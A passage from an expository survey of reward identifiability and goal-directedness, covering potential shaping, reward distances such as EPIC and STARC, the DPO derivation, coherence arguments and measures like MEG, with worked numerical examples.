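Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If we know nothing about where actions lead, shaping is the only change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, that is sure to preserve the optimal policies. Jenner and colleagues show that in many cases where we know some moves are impossible, shaping is still the only addition sure to preserve them. For example, we may know that a robot on a grid can't jump between distant squares, but not where the walls are. In this example, their proof requires that, for all we know, the robot could choose between any two squares it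 might reach next.

### What each kind of data leaves open

If we know exactly where every action leads, more changes to the reward become undetectable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) classifies the undetectable changes for several kinds of data. It treats each kind of data as a function of the reward, so no amount of that data can distinguish two rewards that produce the same output.

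One of their transformations, S'-redistribution, uses the fact that only average rewards matter to the agent. If an action leads to the kitchen or the corridor with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 for the two outcomes have the same effect as rewards of 2 and 2. Redistribution also allows any reward for a move that can't happen.

| Data, in unlimited quantity | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect |
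|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A soft-optimal policy, which takes better actions more often | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Changes to impossible steps |
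| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible steps and positive scaling; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
| Preferences among lotteries over whole runs | The changes that noisy comparisons of whole runs can't detect, and positive scaling |

If our agent is optimal, its choice at Start shows only that the route through Mid has the higher return. The reward for moving from Mid to End could be any number above 5/0.9, or about 5.56. A soft-optimal agent reveals more. In one common model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected return from taking the action and then acting optimally, and β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. With β = 1 and returns of 9 through Mid and 5 by the other route, the agent goes through Mid 98 per cent of the time. If the reward for moving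 from Mid to End were 6 instead of 10, the returns would be 5.4 and 5, and the agent would go through Mid only 60 per cent of the time.

We can work out the size of the difference from these frequencies only if we know β. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the behaviour the same, so the unit of reward depends on how error-prone we assume the agent is. People are rarely optimal and rarely fit this model of error exactly, and wrong assumptions about how they err can lead us to infer the wrong reward.

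If a judge scores a fragment only by the rewards within it, comparisons of fragments can even settle whether Mid is a means or an end. Suppose the judge compares the single step from Start to Mid with the single step from Mid to End. A judge with the original rewards of 0 and 10 will nearly always prefer the step to End, while a judge with the shaped rewards of 9 and 0 will nearly always prefer the step to Mid. But a judge who has the original rewards and also gives the first step credit for where it leads could answer just like a judge with the shaped rewards.

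Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while noisy ones also reveal the size of the differences between them, through the frequency of mistakes. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and on having enough data to measure how often mistakes occur for every pair.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory applies again to preferences among lotteries over whole runs, with the return as the utility function. Shaping with a potential that equals k in every starting state subtracts k from every return, which moves the zero of utility. Multiplying rewards by a positive constant changes the unit.

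Most of this ambiguity is harmless if we only want an optimal policy for the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they reveal only the order of the rewards, which doesn't determine which risks are worth taking, as in the example of the walker with the umbrella. Combining two kinds of data can reduce the ambiguity, but only if each rules out reward functions that the other doesn't. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, and suggest observing behaviour in several environments.

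### Results from economics and recent extensions

Economists reached a similar result earlier, in models of people who make a series of choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that two rewards that produce the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential. Their result holds when the reward depends only on the current state and action, and when we know the environment and the discount factor. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends such identifiability results from finite sets of states and actions to more general ones, which can include a robot's continuous range of positions.

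Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also find that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their measure of error ignores changes to the weights that don't affect how well the reward fits the behaviour. More demonstrations make the estimate more precise, but don't help us choose between equivalent rewards.

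To choose between them, we need another assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a result by van der Laan and colleagues (2026) that the reward is fully determined if we know a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For example, suppose we know that the agent can wait in any state and that waiting has zero reward. Shaping would change the reward for waiting in state s to γΦ(s) − Φ(s), which is zero only if Φ(s) = 0, so no shaping is possible. We have learned something about the agent if we know that waiting has zero reward, but if we merely stipulate it, we have only fixed a gauge. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) likewise uses a normalisation to select one reward from each set of equivalent ones.

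These results assume that an agent discounts exponentially, so that a reward t steps away has weight γ^t. Behavioural scientists often find that hyperbolic discounting, with weights such as 1/(1 + t), fits people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who can join a gym for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, and then benefit for 30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, more than the 0 from staying at home. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home. A naive person joins and then gives up, while a sophisticated one foresees this and never joins.

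Skalse and Abate prove that noisy versions of both people reveal their rewards up to a modified form of shaping, which has no simple formula and depends on the environment. In almost any environment, two rewards can produce the same hyperbolic behaviour but different optimal policies under exponential discounting. So an observer who knew everything about a person's gym habits might be unable to tell what the person would do if they discounted exponentially.

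### Preference training of language models

Developers often train language models on human preferences between responses. A person sees a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward model r, which scores responses, using the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1/(1 + exp{−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]}).

This is the same kind of noisy comparison as before, with β = 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that only differences in scores matter. Scores of 2 and 1 for two poems give the first a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and so do scores of 102 and 101. The constant added to both scores can differ between prompts, as a proposition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes explicit.

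A poem that scores 102 is not necessarily better than an answer to a tax question that scores 3, because each prompt's scores can include a different arbitrary constant. These constants cancel when we compare two language models' average scores on the same prompts, so that comparison is valid.

We can think of the prompt as the starting state and the response as the run. The potential has to be the same in every starting state only if the judge compares whole runs with different starts. Here the judge compares responses to the same prompt, so the potential can differ between prompts.

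*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this freedom to train a language model without a separate reward model. In the usual method, the developers look for a policy π that earns a high reward but stays close to a reference model π_ref, with a penalty of weight λ for moving away. The best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp[r(x, y)/λ]/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

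r(x, y) = λ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible response. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's for the same prompt, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains. The developers can therefore put the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust π to fit the human choices.

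Suppose λ = 1 and there are two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model. If their rewards are 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) and 0, then Z(x) = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, and the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The rewards implied by this policy are log(0.75/0.5) ≈ 0.41 and log(0.25/0.5) ≈ −0.69. Both are 0.69 lower than the originals, so the gap is still 1.10. The method selects the one equivalent reward for which Z(x) = 1. The second implied reward is negative only because the policy gives that response less often than the reference model does.

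The derivation relies on the best possible policy, but developers train an approximation to it. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the equivalence between DPO and training with a separate reward model as conditional on an implicit assumption.

### Canonical rewards

To check whether two rewards are equivalent, we can convert each into a standard form, called a canonical reward, and compare the results. Choosing a standard form is a case of gauge fixing. One of several rules for doing this, value-adjusted levelling, comes from *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023). We pick a policy and calculate V(s), the expected return from each state s under that policy. The canonical reward for an action in state s is then the average of R − V(s) + γV(s') over the states s' that the action can lead to.

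With the original agent's rewards, a policy that chooses at random between the two routes gives V(Mid) = 10 and V(Start) = (9 + 5)/2 = 7. The canonical rewards are then 0 − 7 + 9 = 2 for the step from Start to Mid, 10 − 10 = 0 for the step from Mid to End, and 5 − 7 = −2 for the direct step. With the shaped rewards, V(Mid) = 0 and V(Start) = 7, and the canonical rewards are again 2, 0 and −2.

Jenner and colleagues use a different rule. They choose the reward with zero divergence, which means that in every state, the total reward on the steps out equals γ times the total reward on the steps in. Physicists often fix the electromagnetic potential in a similar way, by requiring its spatial part to have zero divergence. Jenner and colleagues show that this reward is also the smallest of all those related by shaping, as measured by the sum of squares. The last row below applies their rule to Start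 and Mid, with the potential at End fixed at zero:

| Reward function | Start to Mid | Mid to End | Start to End | Return through Mid | Direct return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Shaped, with Φ(Mid) = 10 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Value-adjusted, with random choices | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Zero divergence | 1.42 | 1.28 | −1.42 | 2.58 | −1.42 |

The direct route is 4 worse in every row. The canonical rewards are no closer to what the agent really wants than the other two. They also depend on further choices, since value-adjusted levelling requires a policy and zero divergence requires weights for the states and steps. In the last row of the table, these weights are all equal. Jenner and colleagues point out that equal weighting isn't neutral in a continuous environment, because it depends on the coordinates we use to describe the states.

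### Distances between rewards

Canonical rewards also make it possible to measure how far apart two rewards are. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the first such distance, EPIC. Its canonical reward is

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where E is an average over states S and S' and actions A drawn at random. Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers R(s, a, s') by 1, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s by 1, and the formula subtracts that average. The other potentials cancel in a similar way. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of steps, and the distance is √[(1 − ρ)/2]. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and can't exceed 1.

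Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one when the other is correct. This holds even in new environments, provided the steps used to compute the distance adequately cover those that the optimal policies take. To show what can go wrong, they designed a reward called Mirage for a simulated maze. It matches the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005 when they took the steps from an expert's runs, but rose to 0.397 when they mixed in random behaviour. Policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, against −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

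EPIC's averages include steps that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be wildly inaccurate on those steps because they lie outside its training data. The paper proposes a distance called DARD, which takes account of where actions lead. STARC distances do too, and they remove redistribution as well as shaping. They then divide by the size of the canonical reward to remove its scale.

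Two rewards have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees a small loss from using the wrong reward, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. A large distance guarantees that some change in policy would look acceptable under one reward but cause a substantial loss under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance with both guarantees agrees with STARC to within constant factors.

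If we lower the payment for moving from Mid to End from 10 to 6, the canonical rewards become 0.2, 0 and −0.2. These are a tenth of their previous values, so the STARC distance is zero. If we lower the payment to 5, they become −0.25, 0 and 0.25. After scaling, these are the original values with the signs reversed, so the distance is at its maximum. Under STARC, payments of 10 and 6 are therefore equivalent, even though a soft-optimal agent would go through Mid 98 per cent of the time with a payment of 10 and 60 per cent of the time with a payment of 6.

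In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimates are less reliable in continuous environments. In a simulation of a robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, although the true distance was zero. The estimated distances still put the test rewards in the expected order, with the opposite of the true reward furthest away at 1.7.

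EPIC and STARC also differ on when two rewards are equivalent. STARC ignores the reward of 1,000 in the robot's unreachable cellar, but EPIC can count it because a future environment might include a door. Gleave and colleagues show that no distance could guarantee a loss in every environment. For example, if the next state were always random, all policies would have the same return, so no reward could make the agent choose a worse one.

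To measure how wrong a learned reward is, we need the true reward or a good substitute, and outside benchmarks we rarely have either. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained on different data or with different methods, and trusting a large cluster of similar models more. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models share a mistaken assumption about how people choose.

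## Can any behaviour be described as the pursuit of a goal?

Methods for inferring rewards assume that the agent has a reward function and pursues it fairly well. If we drop that assumption, we can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of a goal, because we can always choose a utility function that fits. To make the description informative, we have to limit the utility functions allowed, or ask how much better a goal predicts the behaviour than a rival description does.

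### A utility function for every policy

Suppose a robot drives in circles whatever its sensors detect. We can define a utility function over histories, which are complete records of what the robot observes and does. The function assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is the one the robot's policy prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise. Driving in circles then has an expected utility of 1, and any policy with some chance of doing something else has less. The same construction works for a chess program that always resigns on its first move.

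This utility function is the policy in another notation. We have to know what the robot would do in every situation before we can write the function down, so it can't help us predict anything. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise argues that any observed history is consistent with a coherent agent, because the agent could value that history above every other.

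Random behaviour can be optimal for a goal, but it is never the only optimal behaviour. Suppose a robot at a fork tosses a coin to decide which way to go. If one direction has higher utility, always going that way beats tossing the coin, whose expected utility is the average of the two. If both directions have the same utility, tossing the coin is optimal, but so is everything else the robot could do. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that, in general, a policy is the only optimal one for some goal and environment exactly when it is deterministic.

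They show that this can fail for agents with limited abilities, using a puzzle from game theory about an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, the driver has to take the second of two identical exits, but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always exits, she leaves too early, and if she never exits, she misses both. Exiting with probability 0.5 at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time. No other policy without memory does as well, so the goal singles out a random policy.

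### The dispute about coherence

Coherence arguments try to show that an agent does badly by its own standards if its preferences break the rules of expected utility theory. Some people have used them to argue that advanced AI will be goal-directed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) explains being goal-directed as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

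The usual example is an agent whose preferences run in a cycle. Suppose it holds a film ticket and would pay £1 to swap it for a concert ticket, £1 to swap that for a theatre ticket, and £1 to swap that for the film ticket. A trader who offers these swaps in turn leaves the agent with its original ticket and £3 less. Levine notes that competition may favour agents without such weaknesses, so that the survivors behave like maximisers even if nobody designed them to.

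The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that coherence does not imply goals. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, he reasons that every behaviour maximises some utility function and some behaviours are not goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The reply accepts this argument but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace also disagrees with Shah, arguing that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour.

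The disagreement is easier to follow if we ask what the ticket-holder's utility may depend on:

| What utility may depend on | Could accepting all three swaps be the only best plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history | Yes | This history can have utility 1 and all others 0 |
| The final ticket and money | Yes | The agent might want a film ticket and exactly £3 less |
| The final ticket and money, with more money always better | No | Refusing every swap leaves the same ticket and £3 more |
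| The final ticket only | No | Refusing every swap leaves the same ticket |

Restricting utility to final results is not enough, as the second row shows. We also need an assumption about which results the agent wants, such as more money, or a rule that some differences can't matter to the agent.

Shah is therefore right that the theorems alone don't imply goals. His critics can add a premise about how developers train AI systems. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, a policy that wastes its resources going round in circles will score badly, and training will tend to remove it. This is a good reason to expect some goal-directed behaviour from systems trained on results, but the premise is an empirical claim that may not hold for every system.

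### Planners and rewards

Another way to exclude contrived utility functions is to prefer simple explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that simplicity doesn't help when we don't know how rational the agent is.

They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy. Consider again the person who joins a gym, meaning to exercise, and then goes home instead. At least five pairs fit this behaviour:

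| Planner | Reward | What an assistant with this description would do |
|---|---|---|
| Naive hyperbolic discounting | −1 for joining, −16 for exercising, 30 for the later benefit | Help the person to exercise |
| Naive hyperbolic discounting, after reversing the sign of every reward | 1 for joining, 16 for exercising, −30 for the later benefit | Keep the person from exercising |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Leave things as they are |
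| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Make the person do something else |
| Follow this routine whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. More observation doesn't narrow down the reward, since they already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. But if we assume that the agent is optimal, watching it in several environments can reduce the ambiguity in its reward.

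The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Suppose the first pair in the table needs a program of 1,000,000 bits. We can extend that program to produce the third pair by adding a few instructions: run the planner on the reward, record the resulting policy, and give 1 to each action that matches it. If these instructions take 1,000 bits, the third pair needs at most 1,001,000. The same reasoning applies to any pair that fits, including the simplest, so the contrived pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. Reversing all the signs also takes only a few instructions, so we can't use simplicity to determine even whether the person likes or dislikes the benefits of exercise.

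These results depend on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, a single character could stand for the right pair, so Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which the conversions are short.

They also conjecture that the pair we would find reasonable is more complex than the contrived ones. They argue that it must contain exact information about the person's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate and why the effect is smaller for wine. The policy alone may not settle these details, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently and individuals change their minds about what is rational. The conjecture is less secure than the proofs, but the problem remains without it. If the reasonable pair were as simple as the others, simplicity would still give us no reason to choose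 it.

People nevertheless agree quite often about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share what they call normative assumptions, which don't come from observing behaviour. An example would be that people who say they regret skipping the gym usually mean it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data.

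If we know an agent's goal in advance, we can sometimes infer its beliefs. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that perform well under many changes to their environment. If we know such an agent's utility function, its choices almost always determine an approximate model of the causes that affect its utility. Suppose a doctor wants to cure as many patients as possible. Treatment A works only on patients with a certain hidden factor, and treatment B cures half of all patients. As we raise the proportion of patients with the factor, the doctor switches from B to A at 62.5 per cent. She must expect A to cure 80 per cent of patients with the factor, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. As with Mr Smith's bets, we would get her beliefs wrong if we were mistaken about her utilities.

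### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this approach the intentional stance and contrasted it with the physical stance, which relies on the system's physical make-up. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the choice between the two stances into a statistical comparison.

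In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis is that each move depends only on the previous move and on what is in the next square, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The agent hypothesis is that the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, which they update by Bayes' rule. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigned to the moves, so the lower number is the better fit:

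| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
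| The same moves, if agents may change targets | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

For the straight run, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, in favour of an agent. For the triangle following the walls, a short rule about turning predicts its moves better than a goal of avoiding the walls does, though we could still describe the triangle as having that goal.

The last two rows describe the same moves. The verdict changes because Orseau and colleagues changed what they counted as an agent. They accept that the probability is subjective and depends on the observer's prior assumptions. If we penalise devices for their computing time but don't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, nearly everything may look like an agent, so they suggest a compensating penalty on goals.

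They also discuss some of Dennett's examples. A falling stone could be described as wanting to reach the ground, but this wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. For a thermostat, the rule "switch on the heating when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well without searching ahead. Describing the network mechanically requires a huge list of numbers, while stating its goal of winning takes a few words.

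### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It scores a system by how much better we can predict its decisions if we suppose that it is optimising a given utility function U than if we guess at random.

To avoid assuming that the system is competent, they consider every level of expected utility it could achieve. For each level, they take the policy with the most entropy, which is the most random policy that achieves it. In a Markov decision process, these are the soft-optimal policies π_β, where β again measures how reliably the agent chooses well. The maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, of a policy π is

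MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (log π_β(chosen action) − log(1/n))],

where the sum runs over decisions and n is the number of actions available at each.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and then moves left or right. Utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The predicted probability of moving towards the cheese is then e^β/(e^β + e^−β). For a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best fit is β = log 2 ≈ 0.69, which gives 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The score is the difference, about 0.19.

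| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Best-fitting β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0.69 |

Because we fit β to the behaviour, the unit of utility makes no difference. If we fixed β at 1, the average log probability for the mouse that always goes to the cheese would be −0.13 with U but −0.018 with 2U, so merely changing the unit would make the mouse look more goal-directed.

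MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same when au + b replaces u, for any nonzero a. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows only positive a. Because a can be negative here, a mouse that always flees the cheese scores as highly as one that always approaches it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could distinguish the two mice by giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance.

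If we don't know a system's utility function, we can score the system against every utility function of some chosen variables and take the highest score. If those variables include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, and the triviality argument applies again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

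The score also can't show that a goal is final. Suppose the mouse's choice affects its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese. They prove that the mouse must then score at least as highly for some goal about the cheese as for any goal about hunger. So, as with potential shaping, the cheese can look like an end even if the mouse wants it only as a means to relieve hunger.

### Attributing beliefs and goals together

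Both measures take the environment as given and look for a goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), McGregor and colleagues attribute an environment and a goal to the system together. They interpret a system by imagining an environment for it that includes an event counted as success. The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs and may differ from the real one. An interpretation is permissible if the system's policy maximises the probability that success happens at least once.

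Every policy has at least one permissible interpretation, and usually many. In one trivial interpretation, success is impossible, so nothing the system does could make it more likely.

An interpretation also has to change as the system receives information, and belief and goal then become hard to separate. Suppose a robot can pull two levers, one of which opens a distant gate that the robot can't see. It has two pulls, and we attribute to it the belief that the left lever works with probability 0.6. The best plan is to pull each lever once, which is sure to open the gate. After pulling the left lever, the robot has learned nothing, so by ordinary Bayesian updating the probability is still 0.6. But an agent with that belief, one pull left and the goal of opening the gate would pull the left lever again, whereas this robot pulls the right lever.

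McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always update the attributed belief as if the system knew it had not yet succeeded. On this interpretation, the robot is now certain that the right lever works. They also prove that another interpretation exists in which beliefs update in the ordinary way. For the robot, we could keep the probability at 0.6 and say that opening the gate counts as success only if it hasn't opened already. The left lever then has no chance of success and the right lever has a 40 per cent chance, so the robot's behaviour fits this interpretation too.

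They see this freedom as a strength, because Dennett's stance is the observer's choice. They also question whether it is possible, even in principle, to distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues try to do. Their own results don't rule out comparing how well two descriptions predict behaviour, but they do show that having a permissible interpretation doesn't distinguish agents from non-agents.

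We can rule out some interpretations by considering the system's internal states. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) requires each internal state to correspond to a belief, and each change of state to update that belief by Bayes' rule. A machine with only one internal state can't count as learning anything, because the belief we attribute to it can never change.

### Empty grids and kinds of cheese

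*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its examples are extreme cases for MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and we can work out what that definition gives for them.

In the first example, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard object that wandering at random is then indistinguishable from looking for cheese, and that any agent counts as directed towards things it can't influence. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any utility function it can't affect. All policies have the same expected utility, so the most random one is a coin toss, which predicts the system's behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is the highest possible score in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed.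 That is true, but the highest score in the grid with cheese is 0.69, so a score of zero still doesn't indicate a goal.

However, a mouse that desperately wants cheese also scores zero in the empty grid. MacDermott and colleagues accept this kind of result because they treat the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and they say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

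Their propositions also imply that a stone that craves cheese can't score above zero. The score can't exceed the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of available actions, and a stone with only one action has log 1 = 0. Rajcic and Søgaard's next example replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. They suggest that the answer depends on whether we say the mouse affects its utility. But if both moves have the same utility, the definition gives zero regardless of how we draw the causal diagram. The answer changes only if we choose a utility function that gives the two routes into the hole different values.

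No proposition settles how narrowly to define a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Suppose it can open one of four boxes, where one contains cheddar, one contains brie, and two are empty. If it always opens the cheddar box, its score is log 2 ≈ 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese and log 4 ≈ 1.39 for the goal of getting cheddar. The narrower goal scores higher because it predicts exactly which box the mouse will open. But the mouse might like both cheeses equally and open the cheddar box because it is nearer.

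MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated grid with a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. The best score they found among all utility functions stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy still led to the nearest goal squares and so fitted a narrower goal.

We can settle some questions of granularity by testing more situations. If the mouse opens the cheddar and brie boxes equally often, it scores 0.69 for cheese but only 0.14 for cheddar. We could also move the cheddar further away and see whether the mouse follows it. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection still applies to the unlimited number of distinctions that our tests don't cover.

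The last difficulty Rajcic and Søgaard raise involves two mice that watch each other. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing. MacDermott and colleagues' method can treat the second mouse as part of the environment if its policy stays fixed, but not if its policy changes in response to changes in the first mouse's. Game-theoretic methods can handle this, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

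Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. This is largely right, but a score can depend on a choice of variables without being a matter of opinion. Two observers who agree on the variables, the utility functions and the situations will calculate the same score.

### Short descriptions without goals

A goal can be the shortest way to predict what a system does even if the system doesn't have that goal, although Orseau and colleagues' comparison might suggest otherwise. A marble released anywhere in a smooth bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so "it seeks the lowest point" replaces a long list of starting and resting places. If we make a dent halfway up the side, a marble released just above it may stop there, although the bottom is still lower. Rolling downhill and losing energy to friction explains both results, while the goal only summarises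 where marbles stop in smooth bowls.

A short description of behaviour is better evidence of a goal if it still fits after we change the situation in ways that would make a simple rule fail. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour seen so far. AlphaGo's goal of winning passes such a test whenever the network finds a good move in a position nobody has played before.

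Levine describes a case in which a thermostat fails to warm a room because its output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder. We could still attribute a goal to the thermostat by saying that it wants a warm room and falsely believes that it controls a heater. But then we must also attribute a false belief that no amount of cold air will correct, while the rule "switch on when it is cold" predicts what the thermostat does with either machine.

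## Is the boundary between an agent and its environment real?

An agent's boundary usually follows a real physical boundary, such as an animal's skin or a thermostat's case. But most systems contain several physical boundaries, and physics doesn't determine which one separates the agent from its environment. Moving the boundary can change what the agent controls, which policy is best for it, and whether it counts as an agent. Some of these changes follow exact rules, so we can convert a description that uses one boundary into one that uses another.

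### Four choices behind a judgement of agency

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, by which they mean a set of choices about how to judge. They build on a definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and divide it into four conditions. Each condition requires a choice:

| Condition for being an agent | What we have to choose | Example |
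|---|---|---|
| It is separate from its surroundings | Where the boundary lies | A person feeling their way with a stick, with or without the stick |
| It is the source of its own actions | Which causal variables to include | A falling wall, in a model with or without the wrecking ball that hit it |
| It has a goal | What counts as really pursuing a goal | A broken thermostat that always sets 20°C, which might have the goal of setting 20°C |
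| It adapts its behaviour to the goal | Which changes in behaviour count as adaptation | A working thermostat, whose output changes with the temperature but whose rule never changes |

The argument about goals relies on the fact that every behaviour fits some goal, so we need a further principle to pick out the meaningful goals. On adaptation, Abel and colleagues follow the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who remarked in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

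They conclude that agency depends on the frame because each of its conditions does. But this doesn't quite follow. Whether a ship is moving depends on the frame, and so does whether it is at rest, yet no ship is both in any frame. So even if each condition varies with the frame, whether they are all met may not. To show that a thermostat's agency depends on the frame, we need one acceptable frame in which it meets all four conditions and another in which it fails at least one.

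### Moving the boundary

Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. We can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent without changing what the program does. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that several standard quantities nevertheless depend on this choice.

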